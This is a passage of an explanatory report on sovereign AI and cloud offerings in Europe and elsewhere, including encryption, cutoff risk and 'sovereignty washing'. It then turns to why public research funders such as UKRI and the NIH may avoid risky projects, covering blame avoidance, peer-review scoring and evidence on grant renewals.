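| If updates stop | Works only while Microsoft keeps running it | Indefinitely, according to AWS | Up to 12 months, according to Google | Keeps running but goes out of date |

#### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. A customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can store the key elsewhere and withdraw it at any time. This protects stored files well but AI work less well, because a computer normally has to unscramble data before a model can process them.

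Encryption does not fully protect data from a cloud provider, because the key has to be in the cloud while the data are in use, and the provider could reach it there. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explained this weakness to a parliamentary inquiry, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). Cloud companies respond with "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the machine that even their own administrators cannot enter. Microsoft told the inquiry that this makes it physically unable to obtain the key. Strubel thinks the technique is not yet reliable or widely usable enough to remove the need to trust the provider.

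Public figures suggest that American authorities rarely get European companies' data from Microsoft. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, said the company had never given foreign authorities the data of a French public body, but had handed over a private European company's data once in three years. Microsoft's own reports list one European company in each half of 2025, while the US government sent it 5,587 requests about users in the second half of the year. But these counts of companies leave out individuals, and American law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges, so outsiders can't measure the full risk.

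Holding its own encryption keys does not protect a customer from a suspension of service. A ministry that has the only key to its files still cannot use them if Microsoft has to switch off the service.

#### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened this cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a German parent company with three subsidiaries, which own the equipment and employ the staff. Only people living in the EU may run it, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. An advisory board of five will include at least two people with no ties to Amazon.

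Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* says that the cloud could keep working indefinitely if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world, and that its European staff could maintain it using a copy of the source code. According to DIGIT, AWS also told reporters that the cloud would survive American restrictions on software exports.

The separation should work well if somebody cuts a cable, but an order from Washington is a harder case because AWS still owns the German companies. The Assemblée nationale inquiry notes that American sanctions can bind the foreign subsidiaries and employees of American companies. AWS has promised customers twelve months' notice before it ends any service, but the inquiry doubts that the clause would hold against a presidential order. The German managers must act in the interests of their own company, so they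 might refuse to comply, though no one has tested what would happen if they did.

Responding to fears about the CLOUD Act, AWS says it has given the US government no business or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020. It adds that the law covers any provider operating in the United States, wherever it is based. A European cloud company with an American branch may therefore also be exposed.

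#### S3NS and Bleu

S3NS goes further because it is controlled by Thales, a French defence and technology group, rather than by an American company. Thales set it up with Google, and S3NS's nearly 200 employees run Google's cloud software in French data centres. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, ANSSI's demanding security qualification, which limits any single non-European shareholder to a 24% stake and all non-European shareholders together to 39%. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) is valid for three years and certifies that the service protects against non-European law.

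Bleu, which the French companies Capgemini and Orange own equally, offers Microsoft's cloud and office software in a similar way and has sought the same qualification.

S3NS checks Google's updates before installing them. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that each update first goes to a quarantined system with no customer data. There S3NS analyses the code, runs security checks and compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's before deciding whether to let the update through. It can also read Google's source code.

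These checks protect customers from harmful updates but not from losing updates altogether, a danger SecNumCloud doesn't cover either. Gupta and Haridas, who work for Google, write in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* that a partner such as S3NS could run the cloud for up to 12 months after losing its connection to Google. Damien Lucas, who heads the French cloud company Scaleway, told the inquiry that he didn't see how that would be possible. Scaleway makes 72 updates a day, many to fix security flaws.

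Lucas competes with S3NS, but Strubel confirmed that daily updates are normal for any complex system. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, thought the risks would take half-years to become really serious, because an attacker usually has to get past several defences. S3NS could write some fixes itself, but it could hardly replace Google's engineers, because its system receives about five million component updates a year, or some 25,000 per employee.

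Even a limited grace period reduces the loss from a cutoff. In the earlier example, a country bought $7 billion of AI services a year from one foreign state and needed two years to build up substitutes, so a sudden cutoff cost it $7 billion. If clouds like S3NS kept all those services running for a year after the cutoff, half of the substitutes would be ready when the services failed, and the loss would fall to $1.75 billion. With six months' grace, the loss would be about $3.9 billion.

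That assumes the local cloud runs everything the country needs, including its AI models. When S3NS qualified, it had yet to add managed AI services. Thales later said that S3NS had more than seventy customers and that Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, would be available from the third quarter of 2026.

#### Disconnected clouds

Google Cloud Air-Gapped is a complete system that runs on the customer's premises or in another secure building. It has no connection to Google, so Google cannot look inside it or turn it off remotely. Gupta and Haridas say Google designed it to stay permanently disconnected, and they name the German armed forces, Britain's Ministry of Defence and a NATO agency among its buyers. A customer can choose a local company to operate it instead of Google.

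An isolated system gives the best protection against a sudden cutoff, and missing security updates matter less when attackers cannot reach it over the internet. But the customer has to install every improvement by hand, and an isolated AI model falls further behind each month. Meinhardt and colleagues did not map these systems because many are secret. They also report doubts about how isolated some really are, citing a think tank's warning that many European defence bodies remain exposed to an American cutoff.

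### Nvidia sells equipment, OpenAI sells access

An Nvidia AI factory is a data centre, or a group of them, that Nvidia has designed as a single package of chips, networking and software, so the country doesn't have to find the parts and make them work together. Some can be ready in 90 days. The buyer is often the national telecoms company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar or Telconet in Ecuador. Because a local company runs the machines, an American investigator cannot get the data by serving an order on an American cloud provider.

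Nvidia also supplies Nemotron, a family of open-weight models, and NeMo, a set of tools for adapting models to local languages. A country that owns the chips and has downloaded the model can keep using both if Nvidia or the US government turns against it. But after a few years it will need new chips. It could switch to AMD or Intel, though its programmers would have to rewrite much of their code.

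The software adds a yearly licence fee to the price of the hardware. NeMo is open source, but using it in a live service requires a licence, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026). Licences start at $4,500 per chip per year, so a factory with 1,000 chips would pay at least $4.5 million a year.

OpenAI instead offers partner countries access to its models, sometimes from a data centre within their borders, and the models can be adapted to local languages and public services. The countries cannot inspect the models or retrain them independently. OpenAI says it isn't trying to help countries own their models, since few could build one as good. This is a reasonable argument if a government mainly wants the best available AI in its schools and offices.

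OpenAI for Countries offers little protection against a cutoff. After an order like the one of June 2026, a local data centre that ran only OpenAI's models would be unusable for AI services until someone installed other models, and the data centre's owner might not agree to that. The programme also has close ties to the US government, with which OpenAI coordinates it. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", although Stargate's first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the American research group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI says such partnerships can help these countries become more liberal.

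Nvidia's product gives a country more independence if access is cut off, but OpenAI's probably gives it a better model while access lasts. A government can combine them by using OpenAI's service for ordinary work and keeping an open-weight model ready on its own chips.

### "Sovereignty washing"

Critics call it "sovereignty washing" when a company markets a product as sovereign but the buyer still depends on a foreign supplier. Yew and colleagues note that France's digital minister used the phrase in 2025 to describe American cloud companies' partnerships in Europe. A French deputy made the same complaint about S3NS and Bleu in a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale. The deputy feared that an official label would draw customers to them and hold back clouds built on European technology.

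Even specialists in public purchasing can mistake American software for French. UGAP, France's largest public purchasing agency, showed its customers the nationality of each software company, but its method listed the American products VMware and Zoom as French. UGAP's president put the American share of spending through its software contract at 44.5%. When the Assemblée nationale inquiry looked more closely at the fifty largest suppliers, American companies accounted for 79%. A small town council without UGAP's expertise has little chance of judging a "sovereign" AI service correctly.

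The companies and their partners can rightly say that most of these products keep citizens' data in the country, and that many give local developers their first access to advanced chips after years of waiting behind other buyers. Local alternatives are not independent either. Every smaller company that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed relied on some foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, plans an Australian model but uses Nvidia's chips. Capgemini, which half-owns Bleu, argues in *From policy to platform* that what matters is "keeping dependence at an acceptable level".

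Whether a sovereign product reduces a country's reliance on the supplier depends largely on how it affects the time needed to replace that supplier. S3NS's year of grace cut the loss in the example from $7 billion to $1.75 billion, assuming that substitutes still took two years. But if customers felt safe, built much more on Google's tools and stopped buying from European rivals, replacement might take four years. Three-quarters of the supply would then still have no substitute when the year of grace ended, and the total loss would be almost $7.9 billion, compared with $7 billion for an ordinary cloud with no grace period.

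There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger. Meinhardt and colleagues think packages that cover several layers of the AI stack carry the greatest risk of lock-in. This seems right, because a buyer of a whole AI factory would have to replace several things at once.

### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with the concessions that British and American oil companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. A concession gave a company exclusive rights to a territory's oil, usually in return for royalties. The researchers studied histories of the oil industry, Nvidia's blog posts about sovereignty, and other companies' sales material, so their comparison shows more about how companies present such deals than about how well the products work.

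Nvidia talks of partnership and national leadership, much as Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership" and described itself as helping to build a modern nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over money with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from who should control the oil to technical details, where the company had the advantage. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in encryption and other "sovereignty controls", which turn a political question about American power into a choice of software settings.

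The comparison with oil is most useful on skills. Oil companies trained many local people, but mainly to operate the companies' equipment, and kept research and engineering abroad. When oil-producing countries later took formal ownership, they still needed foreign experts and often could not check what the companies were doing. S3NS's access to Google's source code is a real improvement on that, but reading code is much easier than developing it.

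Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with oil companies is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy what the host country already had, whereas AI companies come to sell something. Oil also has to be extracted where it is found, while a company can build AI almost anywhere. Still, they argue that AI companies may take resources too, such as electricity and data. Iceland, for instance, gave OpenAI language data as part of a partnership to preserve Icelandic.

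The difference matters more for bargaining power than they acknowledge. Oil-producing countries could eventually take over the industry because they owned the oil and the companies needed it. A government that seized an AI factory would still have to buy its next chips from Nvidia or a competitor.

After Saudi Arabia nationalised Aramco, the company began scoring its suppliers on how much they trained and paid Saudis and how much research they did in the kingdom. Yew and colleagues suggest similar measures for sovereign AI, which would distinguish general skills from training in one company's products. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. How much that adds to India's independence depends on how many of them could do the same work on another company's chips.

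## Why would a public research funder avoid risk?

A government that does not want to rely on Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI can pay for its own research, models and computing centres. Much of this money passes through public research funders. Britain's largest, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had a budget of £9.6 billion in 2023–24. Scientists often accuse these funders of risk aversion, which means preferring a safer project to a riskier one with the same or a higher expected value (the average result over many imagined attempts). Such caution would be puzzling, because in theory a government can bear risk better than almost anyone else.

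### Why a government could ignore risk

Private investors usually want a higher return for taking a risk. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind asked whether governments should too. They concluded that when the public bears the risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

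Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose £1 billion, and 30 million taxpayers with incomes of £30,000 share the result. Each gains or loses about £33. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly half their risk aversion, times the variance (here £33 squared), divided by their income. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites an estimate of 1.5 for risk aversion, based on British insurance markets. At that value, each taxpayer would pay about 3 pence to avoid the gamble. Together they would pay about £0.8 million, less than 0.1% of the sum at stake. If a thousand investors with £10 million each shared the same project instead, they would pay £75,000 each to avoid the risk, or £75 million in total.

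Doubling the number of taxpayers who share a project's risk halves each person's share and cuts the cost of the risk to each person to a quarter. Twice as many people bear that cost, so the total halves. With enough taxpayers, the total cost almost disappears, even if the government has no other projects whose gains could offset the losses.

Foldes and Rees list the conditions for this result in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977). The government has to collect all the benefits, pay all the costs and pass on the difference through taxes. The project's returns must be independent of what people would earn without it. Each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

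These conditions often fail. A new reservoir may flood one valley, whose residents bear a large loss that the government does not fully compensate. An electricity grid has to grow with the population, so each person's share stays the same size. Everyone receives the whole of a public good, such as clean air, so adding people does not dilute its risk. Returns from infrastructure and basic industries tend to rise and fall with national income, so losses come when taxpayers are already poorer. Foldes and Rees add that it is hard to keep a project's returns independent of people's incomes once the government taxes them or spends part of them on other things. They conclude that the theorem applies only in very restricted circumstances.

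A project's link with the economy can also make it more attractive, if the project helps most when people are poorest. The OECD gives the example of a flood defence that saves a farmer £350 in a flood and costs £100 otherwise. With a flood one year in five, the farmer loses £10 a year on average. But the defence pays out when the farmer is poorest, so a farmer with risk aversion of 1.5 would still be about £7 better off with it. A public computing centre might work the same way if its main purpose were to keep hospitals and ministries running after a foreign supplier cut them off. If it mostly rented chips to AI companies, its income would probably fall in a recession, and the government should be more careful.

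Research grants are too small for most of these objections to matter. The average competitive UKRI grant in 2022–23 was £0.5 million, less than two pence per taxpayer. A discovery's benefits may be a public good of very uncertain size, but the most a funder can lose is usually the grant. Taxpayers should therefore want a research funder to pick the projects with the highest expected value, even when they will probably fail.

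### Credit and blame

Ministers, officials and scientific reviewers choose the projects, and a failure can harm them significantly. Suppose an official choosing between a safe project and an ambitious one gains 1 point for any success and loses 3 for any failure.

| | Safe project | Ambitious project |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the public if it succeeds | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 0.9 | 0.1 |
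| Expected value to the public | 0.9 | 2 |
| Official's expected points | 0.6 | −2.6 |

The official's points are 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 for the safe project and 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 for the ambitious one. The official therefore picks the safe project, although the ambitious one is worth more than twice as much to the public.

Without a penalty for failure, the official would still choose the safe project, scoring it 0.9 against 0.1 for the ambitious one, because a success earns 1 point whether it is worth 1 or 20 to the public. To prefer the ambitious project, the official would need more than nine times as much credit for its success as for the safe project's, or more than 33 times as much if the penalty stayed.

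Judging the official on many projects at once would help. Fifty safe projects would be worth 45 on average. Fifty ambitious ones would be worth 100 on average and, if they succeed or fail independently, would be worth more than 45 about 89% of the time. But review panels generally consider proposals one by one, as *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) points out. Nobody therefore has to ask how much risk the whole collection should contain.

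The numbers in the table are invented, but political scientists have good reasons to think that blame matters more than credit. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians may judge their officials in a similar way. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan in which performance data made politicians more willing to hold public managers responsible only when it showed poor results. Publishing more data could therefore make managers more cautious.

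Passing the buck is one of the strategies on Weaver's list, and a panel of outside experts makes it easier. If a project fails, officials can point to the panel's advice, provided they followed it. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors make small exploratory grants without outside review. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the programme was very successful at producing important science, yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available. They may have feared blame, but they may also have lacked time or suitable proposals.

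Funders also need successes to show to the people who set their budgets. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the biologist Carl Bergstrom recalls a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances. "They don't even notice the irony," he says.

### Audits and budgets

The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, has asked UKRI to be bolder, even though auditors have a reputation for making officials timid. Its *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) examines how UKRI awards grants. UKRI describes its appetite for risk in choosing research as "open" to "bold", meaning that it will take high risks for potentially high rewards. The auditors held focus groups with 14 staff who influence funding decisions and received 22 replies to a follow-up survey. Some of these people did not clearly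 understand how much risk UKRI wanted them to take, or at what stage they could affect a decision. The samples were small, but UKRI itself had identified the staff as influential.

The same audit suggests why staff might hesitate. UKRI wants to take bold scientific risks but has almost no appetite for fraud, so its staff must be strict about the accounts of even a daring experiment. Missing paperwork is easy to prove, but nobody can identify the discovery a rejected applicant would have made. None of UKRI's formal objectives was specific, measurable or tied to a date, so an official who backed a failed project could not easily show what the risk had been for. The Independent reported that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the parliamentary committee on public spending, also criticised the lack of measurable objectives.

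Research often takes longer than a government's budget cycle. UKRI told the auditors that science needs steady funding over several years, but it had promised so much of its future budgets to existing projects that it had limited money for new programmes. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that short political cycles and demands for accountability together push funders towards projects with early results. The budget process can also delay expensive equipment. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* reports that fragmented funding had slowed the replacement of British supercomputers.

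### How reviewers' scores add up

Most competitive grants use peer review, in which other scientists score proposed research before the funder decides. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes the procedure at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. A few panel members separately score each proposal. The NIH averages their scores and drops the worst proposals without discussion. The panel discusses the rest, every voting member gives a final score, and the NIH averages these scores. With a few exceptions, it then funds proposals in order of score, starting with the best, until the money runs out.

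Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. The first proposal gets 8, 8 and 8, and the second gets 10, 10 and 3. If the funder ranks proposals by their average score, the first wins by 8 to 7.7, even though two of the three reviewers gave the second full marks. If the funder used the middle score instead, the second would win by 10 to 8.

Discussion among reviewers can lower the second proposal's score further. Stephan and Franzoni cite an experiment in which reviewers lowered their scores after learning that a colleague had given a lower one, but did not raise them after seeing a higher one. If the two enthusiasts dropped their scores from 10 to 8 and the critic stayed at 3, the average would fall to 6.3.

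The average makes sense if all three reviewers are trying to estimate the same quality and make random mistakes. The critic may have spotted a fatal flaw. But disagreement can be a sign that a project might turn out either very well or very badly, and an average discards that information. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects. The researchers systematically preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, and this preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. It weakened when budgets were tight but did not disappear. Carson and colleagues estimate that taking this preference into account would change marginal NIH funding decisions for 10% of projects.

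A single score also doesn't separate a project's value from its chance of success. A reviewer may give the same low mark to a proposal they think has a small chance of leading to a breakthrough and to one they think will almost certainly produce something minor. The funder can't tell from the scores which proposal might lead to the breakthrough.

A public funder can avoid risk even if its reviewers are not timid. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock assessments of proposals that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did, but a reviewer's own tolerance for risk made no difference. Choosing more risk-tolerant reviewers might therefore achieve little if they still score proposals in the same way.

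### Asking for results before the research

Reviewers can reduce their doubts by asking for preliminary results. Working out a protein's structure usually requires growing a crystal of the protein first, and scientists had a saying about how one NIH institute assessed proposals for this work: "No crystal, no grant." The NIH no longer scores preliminary results separately, but many scientists believe the overall score still reflects them.

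Roger Kornberg, who won the 2006 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told the US Congress in 2007 that the NIH had paid for his work on RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes, "only after it became clear it would succeed". When he began, he had no way of producing the enzyme, no hope of growing the crystals and no method for turning them into an image. He said scientists divert some of the money meant for straightforward research to test new ideas, and may be unable to continue even the straightforward research if the ideas fail. The Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* reproduces his testimony.

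Kornberg's experience is not typical, because the testimony comes from a Nobel laureate and not from scientists whose seemingly hopeless projects failed. But his account suggests that public money pays for more risky work than appears in grant proposals. This arrangement also means that the scientist, rather than the funder, bears much of the risk.

Some applicants include risky ideas in their proposals, but only as parts that could fail without endangering the rest of the project. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares research funded by five large European and Dutch grants with research funded by three Dutch prizes. The grant proposals followed this pattern, which the researchers explained in interviews as a response to highly selective peer review.

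Low success rates add to the caution. If an application takes a month to write, a scientist spends an average of five months writing for each grant won when one in five applications succeeds, and twenty months when one in twenty does. When so few succeed, a proposal needs nearly perfect scores from every reviewer, so a single sceptic can block it, and scientists have good reason to drop controversial ideas before submitting them. About 5% of applicants win the NIH's special awards for high-risk research, and Stephan and Franzoni report concern that this low rate discourages people from applying. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) adds that risky ideas need time and a dependable environment, which scientists who are always applying for their next grant do not have.

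Desperation can also lead researchers to take more risks. Musser reports that Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one replied that the academic job market was so hard that it made sense to "gamble quite aggressively". Someone who will probably not get an academic job anyway gives up little by choosing a risky project. That may explain some students' choice of subject, but a risky project that needs a grant still has to persuade reviewers.

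### Gross and Bergstrom's model

Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argue in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that rational reviewers would turn down some ambitious research even if they had no fear of blame. Ex ante review takes place before the work is done, as with a grant proposal, and ex post review takes place afterwards, as with a journal submission. They assume that research is valuable when it changes what scientists believe. In their model, an experiment's expected value is the average value of the changes in belief that its possible outcomes would cause, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

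A public research funder's caution depends on who estimates the probabilities of a project's possible results. A scientist who plans to publish uses her own estimates when choosing a project, because journal reviewers will judge the paper once the results are known. Grant reviewers judge the proposal before then, so they have to use their own estimates.

Suppose a scientist is certain that a theory is true, everyone else gives it a 10% chance, and an experiment would settle the question. Gross and Bergstrom use a numerical example in which a change in belief is worth the square of its size. The scientist expects her colleagues' belief to rise from 0.1 to 1, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Grant reviewers see a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance that their belief will fall from 0.1 to 0, which is worth 0.1² = 0.01. They therefore value the experiment at 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

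Now suppose she could instead study a question where everyone, including her, thinks both answers are equally likely. Either answer would move beliefs by 0.5, so she and the reviewers value this experiment at 0.25. If she cares only about publishing, she will choose the first experiment, but if she needs a grant, she should propose the second. Unlike review beforehand, reward after the work lets her profit from an unusual belief that turns out to be correct.

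A scientist cannot benefit from every unusual belief, however. Because most experiments leave some doubt, colleagues who are almost certain of the answer will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. The model therefore predicts that scientists who want to publish will also avoid questions their field considers settled.

A proposal's score can depend heavily on whether reviewers are told to consider their colleagues' beliefs or only their own. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a mission that would settle whether there is life on Mars, in a field where 70% of scientists are convinced there is none and 30% are equally convinced there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to anyone it surprises and 0 to everyone else. Reviewers who consider only their own beliefs value the mission at 0, because none of them expects to be surprised. If they consider their colleagues' beliefs, the doubters value it at 0.3,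 because they expect the answer to surprise the other 30%, and the believers value it at 0.7. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Funders often do not tell reviewers which approach to take.

This average equals what scientists in the field would expect, on average, from publishing the result. Review beforehand therefore does not necessarily undervalue the mission overall, but it removes the advantage of scientists in the minority, who would have expected 0.7.

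The model does not show that this caution is a mistake. If the 10% in the first example is accurate, the reviewers are right to value the experiment at 0.09, and the scientist is overconfident. Gross and Bergstrom say they describe how review shapes research without judging whether the effect is good. They also treat each choice as a single event, ignore competition between applicants and assume the questions are equally important. They study the risk of disagreeing with one's field, so their model applies less to building a supercomputer, which may run late or over budget even if every scientist wants it.

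Rewarding finished work also discourages risk, an effect Gross and Bergstrom analysed in a 2024 paper. Scientists judge each other mainly by results, so a researcher whose bold experiment fails may have nothing to show for years of work. Paying scientists by the hour would remove that danger, but Musser quotes Bergstrom as not wanting anyone "looking over my shoulder and counting face time".

### The case for caution

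Taxpayers cannot withdraw their money from a funder they distrust, so they rely on rules and audits to protect it. The National Audit Office's *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation* reports that UKRI identified £4.6 million of fraud in 2023–24 and recovered £80,000. The fraud it found was less than 0.1% of its £6 billion of grants, but its counter-fraud team was understaffed and had a backlog of cases, so the true amount may have been higher. The auditors treat controlling fraud well as a condition for taking bold scientific risks. A funder that loses money to fraud will find it harder to defend spending on experiments that fail.

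Peer review also protects science from political favouritism. If ministers or officials had more freedom to fund unusual ideas, they could also use it to fund their friends. Under the Haldane principle, now part of British law, decisions to fund individual projects should follow an assessment of their quality and likely impact. In practice, independent experts make that assessment.

Many risky proposals are weak. Franzoni and Veugelers, who want funders to take more risk, acknowledge that a proposal can be risky or novel without real potential for a breakthrough. In the earlier example, the ambitious project is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 4.5%, the point at which its expected value (20 × 0.045) equals the safe project's 0.9. At 10% it is worth more than twice as much as the safe project, but at 3% it is worth a third less. Reviewers reading a written proposal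 can hardly be expected to distinguish a 3% chance from a 10% chance.

Asking applicants for bolder ideas can make proposals harder to judge. The Good Science Project quotes a survey of ecologists, who agreed strongly that a demand for "transformative" research leads applicants to exaggerate. A scientist who honestly promises modest progress then looks unambitious, and reviewers learn less from every proposal.

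### What companies do differently

An investor who owns a tenth of each project in the example would expect 0.09 from the safe one and 0.2 from the ambitious one, so would choose the ambitious one. Shareholders earn more from a bigger success, while officials usually do not, and shareholders can lose only the money they invested. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, also pay in stages as a company meets its targets, so they can abandon failures before they become expensive. Franzoni and Veugelers doubt that staged funding would suit much of the natural sciences, where even a first test may need costly equipment.

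Company managers can be cautious too, since a failed project can end a manager's career as easily as an official's. As the British data centres showed, companies that take large risks on AI overall may still avoid risk at a particular site. Large companies can also spread risk among many people, as governments do, because they may have millions of shareholders who also own shares in other companies.

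Shareholders keep only the gains that their company can charge for. If a company could sell everything the safe project produced but only a twentieth of what the ambitious one did, it would expect 0.9 from the safe project and 0.1 from the ambitious one, so it would choose the safe one, as the cautious official would. Basic research often has this problem, because competitors can use a published discovery without paying for it. When deciding what to fund, a government can count the wider benefits that no company can charge for.

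## Does the evidence show that public funders avoid risk?

Most studies suggest that public funders are somewhat less likely to fund risky or unusual projects than comparable safe ones, but still fund some. The best evidence comes from medical research in the United States. It is much less informative about whether the caution does any harm.

### Why risk is hard to measure

A project's risk depends on the full range of outcomes it could have had, but researchers usually see only the one that occurred. A grant that led to a famous discovery may have looked safe at the start. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) defines risk taking as a scientist's choice, made in advance, to commit effort to a project whose possible outcomes are more spread out, or less well understood, than those of the alternatives. Nobody records these possible outcomes when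 a funder awards a grant, so outsiders have to infer them later from published papers.

Many studies measure novelty instead of risk, because a computer can count new terms or unusual combinations of topics. Novelty and risk often go together, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give examples where they do not. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the idea was fairly easy to test. They looked for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some himself. Making insulin with spliced genes in the late 1970s was less novel but riskier. Scientists already knew the basic method, but the work was technically difficult and rival teams were racing to finish it.

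Rejected proposals would help show whether funders avoid risk, but funders rarely release them. The NIH even destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect the reviewers' confidentiality. Without the rejected proposals, a cautious funder looks the same as a neutral funder with cautious applicants. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply, 100 of them with bold projects, and the funder accepts a fifth of each group. It then funds 20 bold projects and 180 safe ones, so nine in ten funded projects are safe even though the funder has no preference.

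Applicants may well hold back their boldest ideas. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private scheme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some wanted to test ideas that others thought unlikely to work. If scientists never submit such ideas, even a complete archive of proposals would not show the full effect of a funder's caution.

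### Which grants does the NIH renew?

Azoulay and Greenblatt had no rejected proposals to study, so they studied renewals. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, supports a scientist's laboratory for several years, after which the scientist can compete for another period of funding. The study covers 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, involving 37,222 scientists. The NIH renewed the grant after 45% of these periods.

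Azoulay and Greenblatt measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced. They then compared the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest grants, allowing for differences in the scientists' age, past funding, citations and other factors.

| Measure | What makes a grant risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
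| Disruption | A paper that later papers cite without citing the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that appear in no other funded proposal from the same panel and institute that year | 4.0 points lower |

The tenths for disruption are tenths of all biomedical papers published in the same year, not of grants. The figures come from the February 2025 version of the study. Azoulay and Greenblatt have since revised it, and they still report markedly lower renewal rates for riskier grants on all four measures in the new abstract.

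A gap of 9.5 percentage points means the riskiest grants were about a fifth less likely to continue than the safest. But more than half of each gap exists because very safe grants were renewed more often than typical ones. Compared with the middle 80%, the safest tenth had renewal rates 2.7 to 8.9 points higher, while the riskiest tenth had rates only 1.3 to 4.4 points lower. Compared with a typical colleague, a scientist therefore loses little by taking unusual risks and gains more by avoiding risk altogether.

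These are correlations, and some may have other explanations. A grant with one celebrated paper and several that nobody cites counts as risky, but the scientist may just have done uneven work. A scientist who has changed subject may prefer to apply for a new grant instead of a renewal, and the data do not show who applied for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most scientists did. In 2015 the NIH approved 34.5% of renewal applications, close to the 35.9% renewal rate in their sample. The sample's rate would have been much lower if many scientists had not applied.

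Other gaps in the data probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. The study leaves out grants that produced no papers, and it cannot include projects that the NIH rejected at the start. Both groups are likely to contain many risky projects.

However, the NIH did not penalise novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often a grant's papers combined topics that had first appeared together in the medical literature within the previous three years. Grants with more of these new combinations were renewed more often, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. At least on this measure, the common complaint that the NIH dislikes new ideas is wrong for renewals.

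#### Is the penalty too large?

A funder should reject some risky projects, because many are weak, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the NIH is too cautious. They argue that a sensible funder would tolerate more risk when it knows little about a scientist or a field, because it has more to learn from the result. Yet the penalty for risk was larger for scientists on their first R01 than for established ones. On two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, it was also larger for highly novel research.

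Their other reason is that, among grants the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often than papers from the safer ones. This is what one would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard. For extreme outcomes, though, the result reversed once they allowed for how productive the grant had been before.

The patent evidence is weaker than it looks, because renewed risky grants can have a higher average value than renewed safe ones even when both had to meet the same standard. Suppose the NIH renews every grant with an expected value of at least 5. If the risky grants it renews are spread evenly between 5 and 15 and the safe ones between 5 and 7, the risky ones will average 10 and the safe ones 6. To show that the standard was higher for risky grants, researchers would have to compare the risky and safe grants that only just qualified for renewal.

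### Does the NIH pay for new ideas?

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, started from published papers instead of grants. They searched titles and abstracts for terms from a vocabulary of more than five million, and dated each term by the first paper that used it. They counted a paper as "edge science" if its newest term was only a few years old, then checked which papers by American scientists acknowledged NIH money.

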